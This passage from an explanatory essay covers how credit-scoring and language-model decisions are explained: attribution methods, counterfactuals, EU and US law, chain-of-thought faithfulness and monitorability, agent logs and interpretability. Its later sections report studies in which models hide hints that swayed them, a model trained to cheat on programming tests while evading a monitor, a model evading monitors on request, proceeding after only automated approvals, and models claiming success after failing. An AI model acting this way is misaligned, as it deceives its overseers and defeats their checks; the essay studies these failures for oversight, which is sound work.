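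People who saw the clear model with two inputs were best at guessing its predictions, so readability did make the model easier to predict in individual cases. But they didn't follow its good advice any more closely than other participants did. And when the model made a large mistake, for example about an apartment with more bathrooms than bedrooms, people who could see its workings were worse at correcting it. The researchers think the extra information overloaded them. Pointing out the apartment's unusual features helped, which fits that explanation.

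The participants were ordinary people recruited online, so a trained loan officer might do better. The participants also judged one apartment after another, whereas the researchers in the pneumonia project could examine the asthma rule at length before any hospital relied on it. A bank may therefore benefit more from a readable model by having specialists study it before launch than by showing its workings to the officer who handles each application.

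## Explanations computed after the decision

A bank can keep its neural network and use a separate method to explain each decision afterwards. Researchers call this a post-hoc explanation. Some methods produce a feature attribution, which scores how much each input raised or lowered the output. Others produce counterfactuals. These methods work on almost any model, and the bank can run them without disclosing the model. But they can give different reasons for the same refusal, even when every calculation is correct, because they are designed to answer different questions.

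### Four methods and one refused applicant

The applicant has an income *i* of 0.5 and a debt *d* of 0.6. The network computes

score = max(0, *i* − *d*) − max(0, *d* − 0.5)

which comes to −0.1, and the bank requires 0.2.

The simplest method is the gradient, which measures how fast the score changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay the same. This applicant's income is below their debt, so the income unit gives 0. It would still give 0 if income rose to 0.51, so the gradient for income is 0. Debt is past the halfway mark, so an extra 0.01 of debt lowers the score by 0.01, and the gradient for debt is −1.

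LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) covers a wider area. It generates many fictional applicants similar to the real one, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results, counting the most similar applicants most heavily (Blattner and Spiess, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, 2023). The weights in that formula are the explanation.

For the same network, LIME's answer depends on how closely the invented applicants resemble the real one. If their income and debt each differ from the real applicant's by at most 0.05, nobody's income exceeds their debt and everyone's debt is above 0.5. LIME then gives the same answer as the gradient, 0 for income and −1 for debt. If the invented applicants are instead spread evenly up to 0.4 either side and all count equally, some have more income than debt, and the best-fitting formula gives income a weight of about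 0.38 and debt about −1.06.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings between its members. Here the inputs are the members, and the method divides the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score. Suppose the bank picks a reference applicant with an income of 0.8 and a debt of 0.2, who scores 0.6. The refused applicant scores 0.7 less. To divide this gap, we start from the reference applicant and switch the inputs to the refused applicant's values one at a time, in both possible orders:

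| Order | Effect of income | Effect of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3 | −0.1 − 0.3 = −0.4 |
| Debt first | −0.1 − 0.1 = −0.2 | 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5 |
| Average | −0.25 | −0.45 |

The general formula for the share of input *j* is

φⱼ = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *j*) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group *S* of inputs other than *j*, including the empty group. |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the score when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *j*. With two inputs, the fraction is always ½, so income's share is ½ × (0.3 − 0.6) + ½ × (−0.1 − 0.1) = −0.25, as in the table.

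The shares always add up to the whole gap, here −0.7. Twenty inputs give more than a million combinations to score, so SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), the most popular software for this, usually estimates the shares. It also typically averages over a set of reference people instead of using one.

Integrated Gradients, a related method for neural networks, follows a straight line from the reference applicant's inputs to the refused applicant's. For each input, it averages the gradient along that line and multiplies the average by the total change in the input. The income unit is active for the first six-sevenths of the line, so income's share is −0.3 × 6/7, or about −0.26, and debt's is about −0.44.

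A counterfactual method searches for a similar applicant whom the bank would have approved. Changing one input is enough only if income rises to at least 0.9 or debt falls to at most 0.3. Some combinations also work, such as an income of 0.7 with a debt of 0.5. A program that looks for the nearest approval needs a definition of distance. The nearest point by straight-line distance is an income of 0.65 and a debt of 0.45. If the program instead adds the two changes together, that point ties with the debt cut alone, at a total change of 0.3. Every combination between them has the same total, so the program has to choose arbitrarily.

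### Which answer belongs in the letter

| Method | Income | Debt | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | −1 | How would a tiny change affect the score? |
| Shapley values | −0.25 | −0.45 | How much of the gap from the reference applicant is due to each input? |
| Counterfactuals | Raise to 0.9 | Or cut to 0.3 | Which single change would have won approval? |

A refusal letter based on the gradient would name debt as the only reason. This is accurate for small changes, and even an income of 0.6 would not have changed the score. But the applicant could reasonably conclude that a better-paid job wouldn't help, although an income of 0.9 would have got them the loan.

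A letter based on these Shapley values would list debt first and income second, but a different reference can change the order. The official commentary on Regulation B lets an American lender compare a refused applicant with the average of those who only just passed. In a slow month there may be only one such person. If that person has an income of 0.9 and a debt of 0.6, their debt matches the refused applicant's, so the whole gap of 0.3 is attributed to income. If they have an income of 0.5 and a debt of 0.3, the whole gap is attributed to debt. Both people score exactly 0.2, and a bank that chose between them could truthfully give either reason.

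For someone who wants to apply again, the counterfactuals are the most useful answer and the hardest to misread. The letter should give both in euros. If the bank also names the input that mattered most, it should say who it compared the applicant with.

### Data scientists with conflicting explanations

People often have to choose between explanations without knowing why they differ. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They cared whether the methods agreed on the top inputs, their order, and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction, but didn't mind if the numbers differed. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards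 a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and several based on gradients. One test used a neural network trained to reproduce the risk categories of COMPAS from seven inputs. In 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for several defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on a German loan-applicant dataset with twenty inputs. It was also at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression.

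On news articles, most pairs of methods gave fewer than a tenth of the top words the same rank. On photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked the importance of regions in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the input, ranked individual pixels with almost no correlation (0.001).

The researchers also showed conflicting explanations to 25 people from universities and companies and asked which they would rely on. About a third of the reasons people gave concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition is risky because it leads people to reject surprising explanations. In the pneumonia project, it could have led researchers to dismiss the asthma rule, which was the fault they needed to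 find.

Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven had personal rules for choosing a method, five had no clear way to decide, and only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful. The paper's headline figure, that 86 per cent used arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do, therefore refers to 12 of these 14 people. The result is still worrying because their employers may rely on these explanations.

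*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training the network so that explanation methods agree more, with the developer choosing how much agreement to aim for. This would make the choice of method matter less. However, two methods can agree and still fail to answer the applicant's question.

### What an attribution leaves open

A person who reads that debt contributed −0.45 will probably assume that less debt would have helped. That is correct for the loan network, because more debt can never raise the score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that the assumption isn't safe in general.

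Suppose a network uses only debt. The reference applicant has a debt of 0.2 and scores 0.5, while the refused applicant has a debt of 0.6 and scores 0.1. Any method whose shares add up to the whole gap must give debt −0.4. But the network could behave in at least two ways:

- The score falls steadily as debt rises, so borrowing less would help.
- The score falls to 0 at a debt of 0.5 and then starts rising, so borrowing slightly more would help.

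The attribution is −0.4 in both cases, so the applicant can't use it to tell which way to go.

The theorem covers SHAP, Integrated Gradients and any other method whose shares add up to the gap and which, when a model adds up separate effects, gives each input the share it would get by itself. Suppose someone uses such an attribution to judge whether the score rises or falls with an input. Their chance of recognising a rising score plus their chance of recognising a falling one can't be guaranteed to exceed 1, so someone who always recognises a rising score may never recognise a falling one. Flipping a coin also gives a total of 1, with a 0.5 chance of recognising each.

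This is a worst-case result over all the models that a flexible type of network could represent. It doesn't show that SHAP is wrong about any particular bank's model, and someone who knows that more debt never helps can rule out the bad cases. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained networks on real data, ten for each of five tables, one of them about credit approval, and three sets of images. They tested whether attributions could predict the effect of changing an input by up to 10 per cent of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables but failed on others, and on images every method was close to guessing.

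Their solution is to decide exactly what the user wants to know and then run the model enough times to find out. In one example, the user wants to know whether a small change to any of ten inputs would noticeably alter the output. If the output can't change too steeply, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect such an effect more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. A computer can do that quickly for a small credit model, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs varied together.

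Correlated inputs cause another problem. Suppose a bank records both an applicant's salary and their average monthly deposits, which contain nearly the same information. One accurate network may rely mostly on salary and another, equally accurate, mostly on deposits. A ranking of the inputs that is faithful to each network has to differ between them, so it can't also be stable, meaning the same for both. Ranking the two inputs as tied would avoid the conflict but leave the ranking incomplete. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete in this situation. A bank can avoid the problem by reporting salary and deposits as a single reason. The paper also includes a template for disclosing that a ranking is unstable.

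The type of model also affects which of these qualities an explanation has. Uddin (2026), in *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?*, studied fraud detection on 590,540 card transactions. XGBoost's explanations were best at finding inputs that changed a fraudulent payment's score when replaced. But a neural network that read each card's history gave the most consistent explanations across retraining.

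### FinRegLab's tests on credit data

Despite these results, some attributions worked fairly well in tests designed around lenders' legal duties. Blattner and Spiess carried out the tests with FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation. JPMorgan Chase and Mastercard's Center for Inclusive Growth were among the funders. Seven companies that sell explanation tools took part, and the researchers added LIME, SHAP and other free tools. They applied each tool to the same credit models, which ranged from logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of inputs. The models used American credit records from 2009 to 2017.

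Nobody knew the true reasons behind each refusal, so the researchers tested the tools indirectly. They looked for other applicants who were similar on the inputs that a tool identified as reasons for a refusal. If those inputs were important, the model should have refused most of these applicants too. The researchers also improved the identified inputs and checked whether the predicted risk of default fell more than when they improved randomly chosen inputs, or inputs closely correlated with the identified ones.

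The best tools passed both tests on simple and complex models, while some did no better than random choice. The best all used a version of SHAP that picks the inputs that most increased the applicant's predicted risk. Tools that used LIME, or picked the largest SHAP values regardless of sign, did well on simple models but poorly on complex ones. Ignoring the sign is a strange choice for a refusal letter, because the letter could list a long record of repaying loans as a reason for refusal when that record greatly lowered the applicant's predicted risk.

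The best tools also mostly agreed with each other, especially once the researchers accounted for correlations between inputs. A complex model might use mortgage payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late as three separate inputs, and two tools might attribute a rejection to different ones. Their answers would match if the three inputs were grouped as "late mortgage payments". Lenders have to do similar grouping anyway to reduce hundreds of inputs to about four reasons. The study didn't test that step because the data provider had hidden the names of many inputs.

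SHAP did well here and badly in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments, but the tasks were different. Blattner and Spiess asked whether the inputs a tool chose mattered more than other inputs, while Bilodeau and colleagues asked what a modest change to one input would do. A lender in the United States mainly needs the principal reasons for a refusal, so the FinRegLab result is more relevant to its notices. An applicant who wants to know what to change needs an answer to Bilodeau and colleagues' question.

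The tools did worse on that question. The researchers asked the companies to suggest changes that could plausibly get each refused applicant approved within a year. For complex models, the suggested changes often didn't reverse the decision unless they were very numerous or unrealistically large. When a model bases its decision on hundreds of inputs, each one has little effect.

Explanations were also a poor guide to making a model fairer. Some companies identified the few inputs that contributed most to the gap between racial groups and recommended removing them. Removing these inputs barely improved fairness and made the predictions significantly worse. Methods that searched automatically for a fairer model did better. The mortgage bank might therefore find that its program relies on addresses, delete them, and still have most of the gap.

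### Do these explanations satisfy the law?

A technically good explanation may still not meet legal requirements. *How should an explanation be?* (Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé, 2025) compares five technical requirements for explanations with five legal ones. The technical requirements include faithfulness and homogeneity; homogeneity means that explanations are equally faithful for different groups of people. If a bank's explanations were accurate for men but unreliable for women, that would be unfair in addition to any unfairness in its lending.

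Like Rudin, they hold that post-hoc explanations can never match a model perfectly. This is generally true of explanations that use a simpler model to imitate the original, as LIME does. But a counterfactual doesn't imitate the model, and the bank can confirm it by running the network once. It is harder to determine whether a true fact about the network is the one the applicant needs.

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, argues that it usually isn't. He fears that companies will give consumers technical output they can't use, a "regulatory fiction" that complies with the law only on paper. In earlier studies he cites, lawyers didn't know how to interpret explanations from LIME and SHAP. Górski wants the bank to give a justification as well, setting out the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and an argument that connects them to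 the decision. He compares this to a court judgment, where judges must give reasons that a higher court can examine but aren't expected to describe what happened in their brains.

The comparison supports asking for more than a list of weights, but a justification can be persuasive without describing how the decision was made. The mortgage bank could argue convincingly from income and debt while its program marked applicants down for their address. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice required an account of the procedure "actually applied", so a bank needs to show that its justification matches what its network computed.

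Górski's argument matters now because of the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive. Article 18(8) gives consumers a right to a clear explanation of a credit assessment that involves automated processing of their data, including its logic and its effect on the decision. Unlike the GDPR's right, it applies even when a machine didn't make the decision alone. Górski thinks it also displaces Article 86 of the AI Act for credit scoring, because the directive already provides the same right. The directive's rules have applied since 20 November 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). The article also describes a systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber, which found that most academic work meant to connect explanation methods with the law fails to do so.

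*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) ranks explanation methods by how well their properties match the Act's requirements. A legal expert first sorted those requirements by questions such as who should receive an explanation and whether it concerns one output or the whole system. The ranking could help a bank choose a method, but a high rank isn't evidence that a refused applicant would understand the explanation.

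### The bank chooses the explanation

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that imperfect methods are only part of the problem. An engineer using SHAP to find a bug in their own model wants the most informative answer. But a bank explaining a refusal has an interest in giving an explanation that is hard to contest, because the applicant may use it to challenge the decision. Since there is no single correct explanation, the bank can choose from many plausible ones without lying.

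The bank has several ways to influence the result:

- **The method.** When Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to one person's prediction, SHAP gave a large share to the first of the twelve inputs, while a method based on counterfactuals gave the largest share to the ninth.
- **The counterfactual.** On the German credit data, there were more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant.
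- **The model.** On the same data, they generated counterfactuals for a boosted-tree model, and fewer than half also worked for a logistic regression that had made the same decision.
- **The reference group.** In an artificial example with two groups of people, comparing someone with everyone instead of with their own group moved almost all of the blame from one input to the other.

Researchers have also shown that a model's owner can deliberately make explanations misleading, but Bordt and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on that. A bank that tries three respectable explanation methods and sends the answer its lawyers like best has followed accepted practice at every step, so an outsider would find it hard to say what it did wrong.

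They conclude that post-hoc explanations are "pointless or even harmful" when the two sides' interests conflict, because an explanation may make an arbitrary decision look objective. An examiner who can query the model would do better to ignore the bank's explanations and test its decisions directly, as with the ten mortgage applications. They accept that the methods are useful for debugging, scientific research and other work where everyone wants the same thing.

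### Fixing the question in advance

The bank has a conflict of interest, but much of its freedom to act on it comes from choosing the method after seeing the results. A regulator could remove that choice by fixing the purpose, the method and the reference beforehand. For example, it could require every refusal letter to list, for each input the applicant can change, the smallest single change that would have led to approval. The bank would then have to tell the refused applicant about both the income of 0.9 and the debt of 0.3. Anyone with access to the network could repeat the search and check that the bank had left nothing out.

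If the purpose is to show applicants how they compare with successful ones, the regulator could instead require Shapley values measured against the average income and debt of everyone approved in the previous quarter. If those averages were 0.8 and 0.2, the bank would have to report −0.25 for income and −0.45 for debt. In the letter, the bank would need to name the comparison and warn that the figures don't predict the effect of changing income or debt. The bank couldn't then pick a convenient reference after each refusal, although it could still influence the averages by choosing whom to approve.

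This fits the evidence from both sides. Blattner and Spiess found that no tool was best for every legal task but some were good at particular ones, and Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task before choosing a method. It can also tell applicants what would have changed the decision, which direct testing by an examiner doesn't. Most applicants can't query the bank's network, so a letter may be their only way to find out.

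Bordt and colleagues could still object that the bank chooses the network, and that an equally accurate one might have produced different counterfactuals. A fixed method can't prevent this. But the letter would be correct about the network that made the decision, and an applicant is entitled to know about that network even if the bank could have used another.

Some models' decisions also have no simple explanation. On a breast cancer dataset, Bordt and colleagues found many counterfactuals that changed only one input for a linear model, but none for a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees), even though both had similarly low error rates. A bank using such a model should have to tell applicants that no single change would have changed the decision. It could then list the smallest combination of changes that would have, using a measure of distance that the regulator had also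 fixed in advance.

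## Explanations that language models write themselves

A bank could replace its loan network with a language model that reads the whole application, including letters and bank statements, and drafts any refusal. The model can also give reasons in ordinary sentences, which feature attributions don't provide. These reasons usually sound sensible, but in experiments they often leave out something that changed the answer.

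### Reasons before and after the answer

A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens, and chooses each one by running everything written so far through its network. In a chain of thought, the model writes its reasoning before its answer, so the network processes that reasoning when it produces the answer. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought, often in a separate channel that users don't see.

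The bank can instead ask the model to justify its decision afterwards, which is another kind of post-hoc explanation. This justification can't have influenced the decision, but it may still be accurate.

A chain of thought can influence the answer, but it doesn't always. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the answers changed. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the answers depended on the reasoning much more on some tasks than on others.

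In either case, good writing is not evidence that an explanation is faithful. Language models learn by predicting text that people wrote, and people's refusal letters cite income and debt. A model that has to justify a refusal will tend to cite them too, whatever produced the decision. Developers then train the model further on answers that human raters prefer, which favours reasons that look good.

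### Hints that change the answer

Researchers can't look up a model's true reasons, so they create cases in which they know one. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint for a different answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change. The researchers then check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

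A bank could run the same test by taking an application that the model approves, adding a note that the branch manager favours refusal, and submitting it again. If the model then refuses the application and cites only debt, its explanation has left out the reason for the change.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to Young, their hints included suggested answers and patterns in the position of the correct answer, which influenced the models' answers without being mentioned in their reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six types of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The unfaithful reasoning was also longer than the faithful reasoning, so a more detailed explanation is not necessarily more accurate.

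Young repeated the test on 12 newer or comparable models, using the same six types of hint and 498 questions. The rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The rates also depend on the classification method, and three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

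An applicant would normally see only the final answer, which leaves out more. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the reasoning and the answers separately for words related to the hint, in 10,506 cases where a model had chosen the wrong answer that the hint suggested:

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning mentions the hint** | 32.4% | 55.4% |
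| **Reasoning doesn't mention it** | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The gap was extreme for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, whose reasoning contained such words in 93 per cent of 819 cases and whose answers never did. A word search is crude, because it counts any reasoning that contains "pattern" or "source" as a mention, even if it doesn't attribute the answer to the hint. Some of the wrong answers may also have been mistakes the model would have made anyway. But the gap between reasoning and answers is large enough that a bank shouldn't assume its refusal letters contain everything in the model's reasoning.

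### Tasks that need written steps

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint statement by some forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, makes the case for reading models' chains of thought. Its argument starts from the design of the transformer. For each token, information passes through a fixed number of layers, and it can return from a later layer to an earlier one only through the text. To do a calculation with more successive steps than the layers allow, a model must therefore write intermediate results into the text and read them back, much as a person uses paper for long multiplication.

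On hard enough tasks, a model has to write out some of the reasoning it uses to reach an answer. On easier tasks, it may not need to but may tend to do so anyway. In either case, the text can help a monitor, a program that reads the reasoning and flags signs of misconduct. For example, models that cheated on tasks have written things like "Let's hack" beforehand. Korbak and colleagues don't claim that the text contains all the relevant reasoning, and they recommend monitoring it alongside other safety measures.

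This argument is much stronger for an agent that plans a long cyberattack than for a model that denies someone a loan. A language model can compare an income with a debt without writing anything, so anything it writes about the comparison is optional and may be incomplete.

Monitorability is how useful a model's written reasoning is to a monitor. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores legibility, or whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, or whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. Several leading models scored highly. A high score shows that the reasoning could lead to the answer, but it doesn't prove that the model got there that way.

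OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on tests that compare a monitor's conclusions with what the model did. The main reason was that Astra's reasoning was shorter and more often nearly empty. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task Astra can manage without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. As models improve, fewer tasks will require them to write out their reasoning.

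One test resembles the note from the branch manager. Adding a patient's opinion to a health question shifted Astra's answers, while the rationale in its reasoning looked independent of that opinion. Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so it helps to read both the reasoning and the final answer. Astra was also better than its predecessor at evading monitors when testers told it to, but OpenAI found no sign that it could hide reasoning that a task required.

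### How training changes the reasoning

Developers can accidentally make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. Long reasoning uses more computing power, so they may reward shorter reasoning, which can remove steps that a monitor needs. If they penalise reasoning that looks bad, the model may learn to leave out the incriminating parts without changing its behaviour. Korbak and colleagues warn that even showing the reasoning to users could make it harder to monitor, because companies would then want to train it to look safe.

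Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, measured both effects. They trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly, and its score for legibility and coverage on hard science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. They also trained a smaller model to pass a set of programming tests while evading a monitor. The version they selected often wrote code that passed the tests it had seen but failed others, and the monitor caught only 1.4 per cent of these cheats.

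They then tried to reverse the damage. Their method has the model write several drafts of reasoning for the same question, each followed by an output. Leaving aside an adjustment for the output's length, each draft earns the reward

ln [ *P*(its output after this draft) / average *P*(that output after each of the drafts) ]

where *P* is the probability that the model assigns. Suppose a model writes two drafts about a loan application. The first argues that the debts are too high and ends in a refusal. The probability of a refusal is 0.9 after this draft and 0.3 after the other, which argues for approval. The average is 0.6, so the first draft earns ln(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41. If both drafts were bland remarks that left the probability at 0.6, each would earn ln 1, which is 0. Training therefore favours reasoning from which a reader can tell what the model will do. A second rule penalises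 changes in the outputs that follow a given piece of reasoning, which makes it costly for the model to develop a private code.

After this training, the monitor caught more of the smaller model's cheats, but still only 37.4 per cent, and it wrongly flagged 3.9 per cent of the other programs. For the model with shortened reasoning, the method recovered 56.3 per cent of the lost score while keeping about 80 per cent of the savings in length.

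OpenAI hasn't established why Astra's reasoning changed, though it is fairly confident that it didn't significantly reward or penalise the reasoning directly. A regulator that relies on chains of thought would therefore need a new measurement for each model, even when the developer tries to protect the chains of thought.

### Predicting the answer to a changed case

Researchers can also test whether a model's explanation helps a reader predict its answer to a similar case. They change some of the facts, ask the reader to predict the new answer, and run the model again to check. Unlike hint tests, this method doesn't become less informative as models become harder to sway.

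Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did this with 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models answered questions such as whether an employee would soon leave or whether a patient had heart disease. Five other language models then predicted each model's answer to a similar case, first without its explanation and then with it. The researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

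gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Explanations delivered between 11 and 37 per cent of the possible improvement in accuracy. A rise from 70 to 79 per cent, for example, would be a gain of 30 per cent, because it is 9 of the 30 points available. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model's own explanations contain some information about it that an outsider couldn't supply.

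But 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the changed case wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men, contrary to that principle. Such failures weren't generally associated with protected characteristics, though. When the models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common if education had changed, but no more common if race or sex had.

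People gain less from these explanations than language models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised the volunteers' accuracy only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, but raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. When language models made the predictions in the study, explanations raised their accuracy by about 15 to 31 percentage points on average, and chains of thought helped them no more than justifications written afterwards. Mayne and colleagues' figures may therefore overstate what a loan officer would learn. The volunteers were few and GPT-4 is old, but Article 14 of the AI Act is meant to help staff resist automation bias, and explanations that add much more confidence than accuracy would make that harder.

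Training can improve these explanations, but mostly in the situations it covers. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded reasoning that let another model predict the answer to a changed question. This raised a monitor's score by 35 points when the change was a planted hint, but improved predictions by only 2 points on more general changes. The improvement also didn't carry over to hints that argued against an answer. A good result on a hint test is therefore weak evidence of how well a model explains its ordinary decisions.

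A bank that can run the model can test whether an address affected a refusal by running the application 30 times with the original address and 30 times with a different one. This is better than asking the model for an explanation. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) investigated unexpected behaviour this way, editing real prompts and collecting 30 responses to each version. Google's Gemma-3-27B, for example, gave the wrong range for a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to one in 30, which showed that the names were causing the mistake. A complete investigation costs about one or two dollars.

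### Recording what an agent did

An agent's result may depend on dozens of earlier steps, including searches, documents and replies from other programs. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, expect that complying with the law will depend more on reconstructing these steps than on presenting a chain of thought. This is their judgement and not an experimental result, but a deployer can record the steps whether or not the model's account of them is faithful. For a lending agent, the record should include:

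- **Inputs:** the application as the agent received it, the bank's instructions, any documents it retrieved, and the version and settings of the model.
- **Tool calls:** every request the agent made to another program, such as a credit database, and the reply.
- **Approvals:** who approved which action, when, and what information they had.
- **Outcomes:** what happened afterwards, such as which letter went out and what changed in the bank's records.

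Suppose the agent refuses an applicant and writes that their debts are too high, because the credit database returned the file of someone else with the same name. The explanation is faithful, since the agent did rely on those debts, but the decision is wrong. The bank can find the error in the log, then rerun the case from the saved inputs with the right file.

The log must identify who or what sent each approval. OpenAI reports that in simulated security tests by the AI Security Institute, Astra often tried to ask the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. An entry that read only "approval received" would not show that the messages were automated. The software around the agent should write these entries, because models sometimes claim success when they have failed.

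Syed and colleagues note that the industry still lacks a standard format for such logs. Even a complete log doesn't show why a model weighed the evidence as it did, and some misconduct can't be recognized from actions alone. An agent that deliberately does poor work may leave the same record as one that makes an honest mistake. So the bank should keep any chain of thought it can access as a lead for investigators, and check what the reasoning suggests by running the case again.

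## Reading the inside of a network

Anyone who has a network's weights can examine its calculation directly, without relying on a second method or on explanations the model generates. For the loan network, this gives a complete explanation in four lines. Researchers who study language models this way have found parts they can read and confirmed some of them by experiment. But those parts cover only a little of what the models do, and equally reasonable methods can produce conflicting explanations of the same network. Two leading AI laboratories now put more effort into practical safety problems than into explaining whole models.

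### Four formulas for the loan network

The network computes

score = max(0, *i* − *d*) − max(0, *d* − 0.5)

and the bank approves a score of 0.2 or more. Each unit is either on, passing on a positive number, or off, passing on zero. Two units give four on-off patterns, and each pattern has a simple formula:

| Income unit | Debt unit | When this happens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | *i* ≤ *d* and *d* ≤ 0.5 | 0 |
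| On | Off | *i* > *d* and *d* ≤ 0.5 | *i* − *d* |
| Off | On | *i* ≤ *d* and *d* > 0.5 | 0.5 − *d* |
| On | On | *i* > *d* and *d* > 0.5 | *i* − 2*d* + 0.5 |

The refused applicant has an income of 0.5 and a debt of 0.6, so the income unit is off and the debt unit is on. Their score is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. The 0.5 in that formula is a constant, not the applicant's income, so the gradient for income was 0. The table also shows something the gradient doesn't, which is that the score can't rise above 0 while the income unit is off, so the bank refuses everyone whose income is no higher than their debt. Once this applicant's income passes 0.6, every further increase raises the score.

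This explanation is completely faithful, because it is the same calculation written another way. Any two auditors with the weights would also produce the same table.

As in verification, each extra unit can double the number of cases, so *n* units can have up to 2ⁿ patterns, though some may be impossible. With only two inputs and one layer, each unit switches on or off along a straight line across the square of possible applicants, and *n* lines cut a square into at most 1 + *n* + *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pieces. Ten units then give at most 56 patterns instead of 1,024. But once a network has as many inputs as units, all 2ⁿ patterns can occur. A table for twenty units and twenty inputs could have over a million rows, too many for anyone to read even though each row would be correct.

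Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a network's behaviour in terms of its internal computations. Researchers look for an explanation that is much shorter than the full table but still true of the network.

### Why one unit can have several meanings

Naming a large network's units one by one, like the income unit and the debt unit, is difficult because some units respond to unrelated things. Researchers who tried it on an early image-recognition network found a unit that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. They call such units polysemantic, and language models seemed to be full of them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units and so can't give each concept its own unit.

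A small example shows how that could work. Suppose a network has two units, which can pass on negative numbers as well as positive ones, and needs them to carry three facts about an applicant:

| Fact | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 1 | 0 |
| Recently divorced | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Applying from abroad | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a fact, a later layer multiplies the units' current values by the numbers in that fact's row, adds the products and sets any negative result to zero. For a recently divorced applicant, the units hold −0.5 and 0.87. The check for divorce gives 0.25 + 0.76, or about 1. The other two checks each give about −0.5, which becomes 0. So the network can recover the right fact even though it has fewer units than facts.

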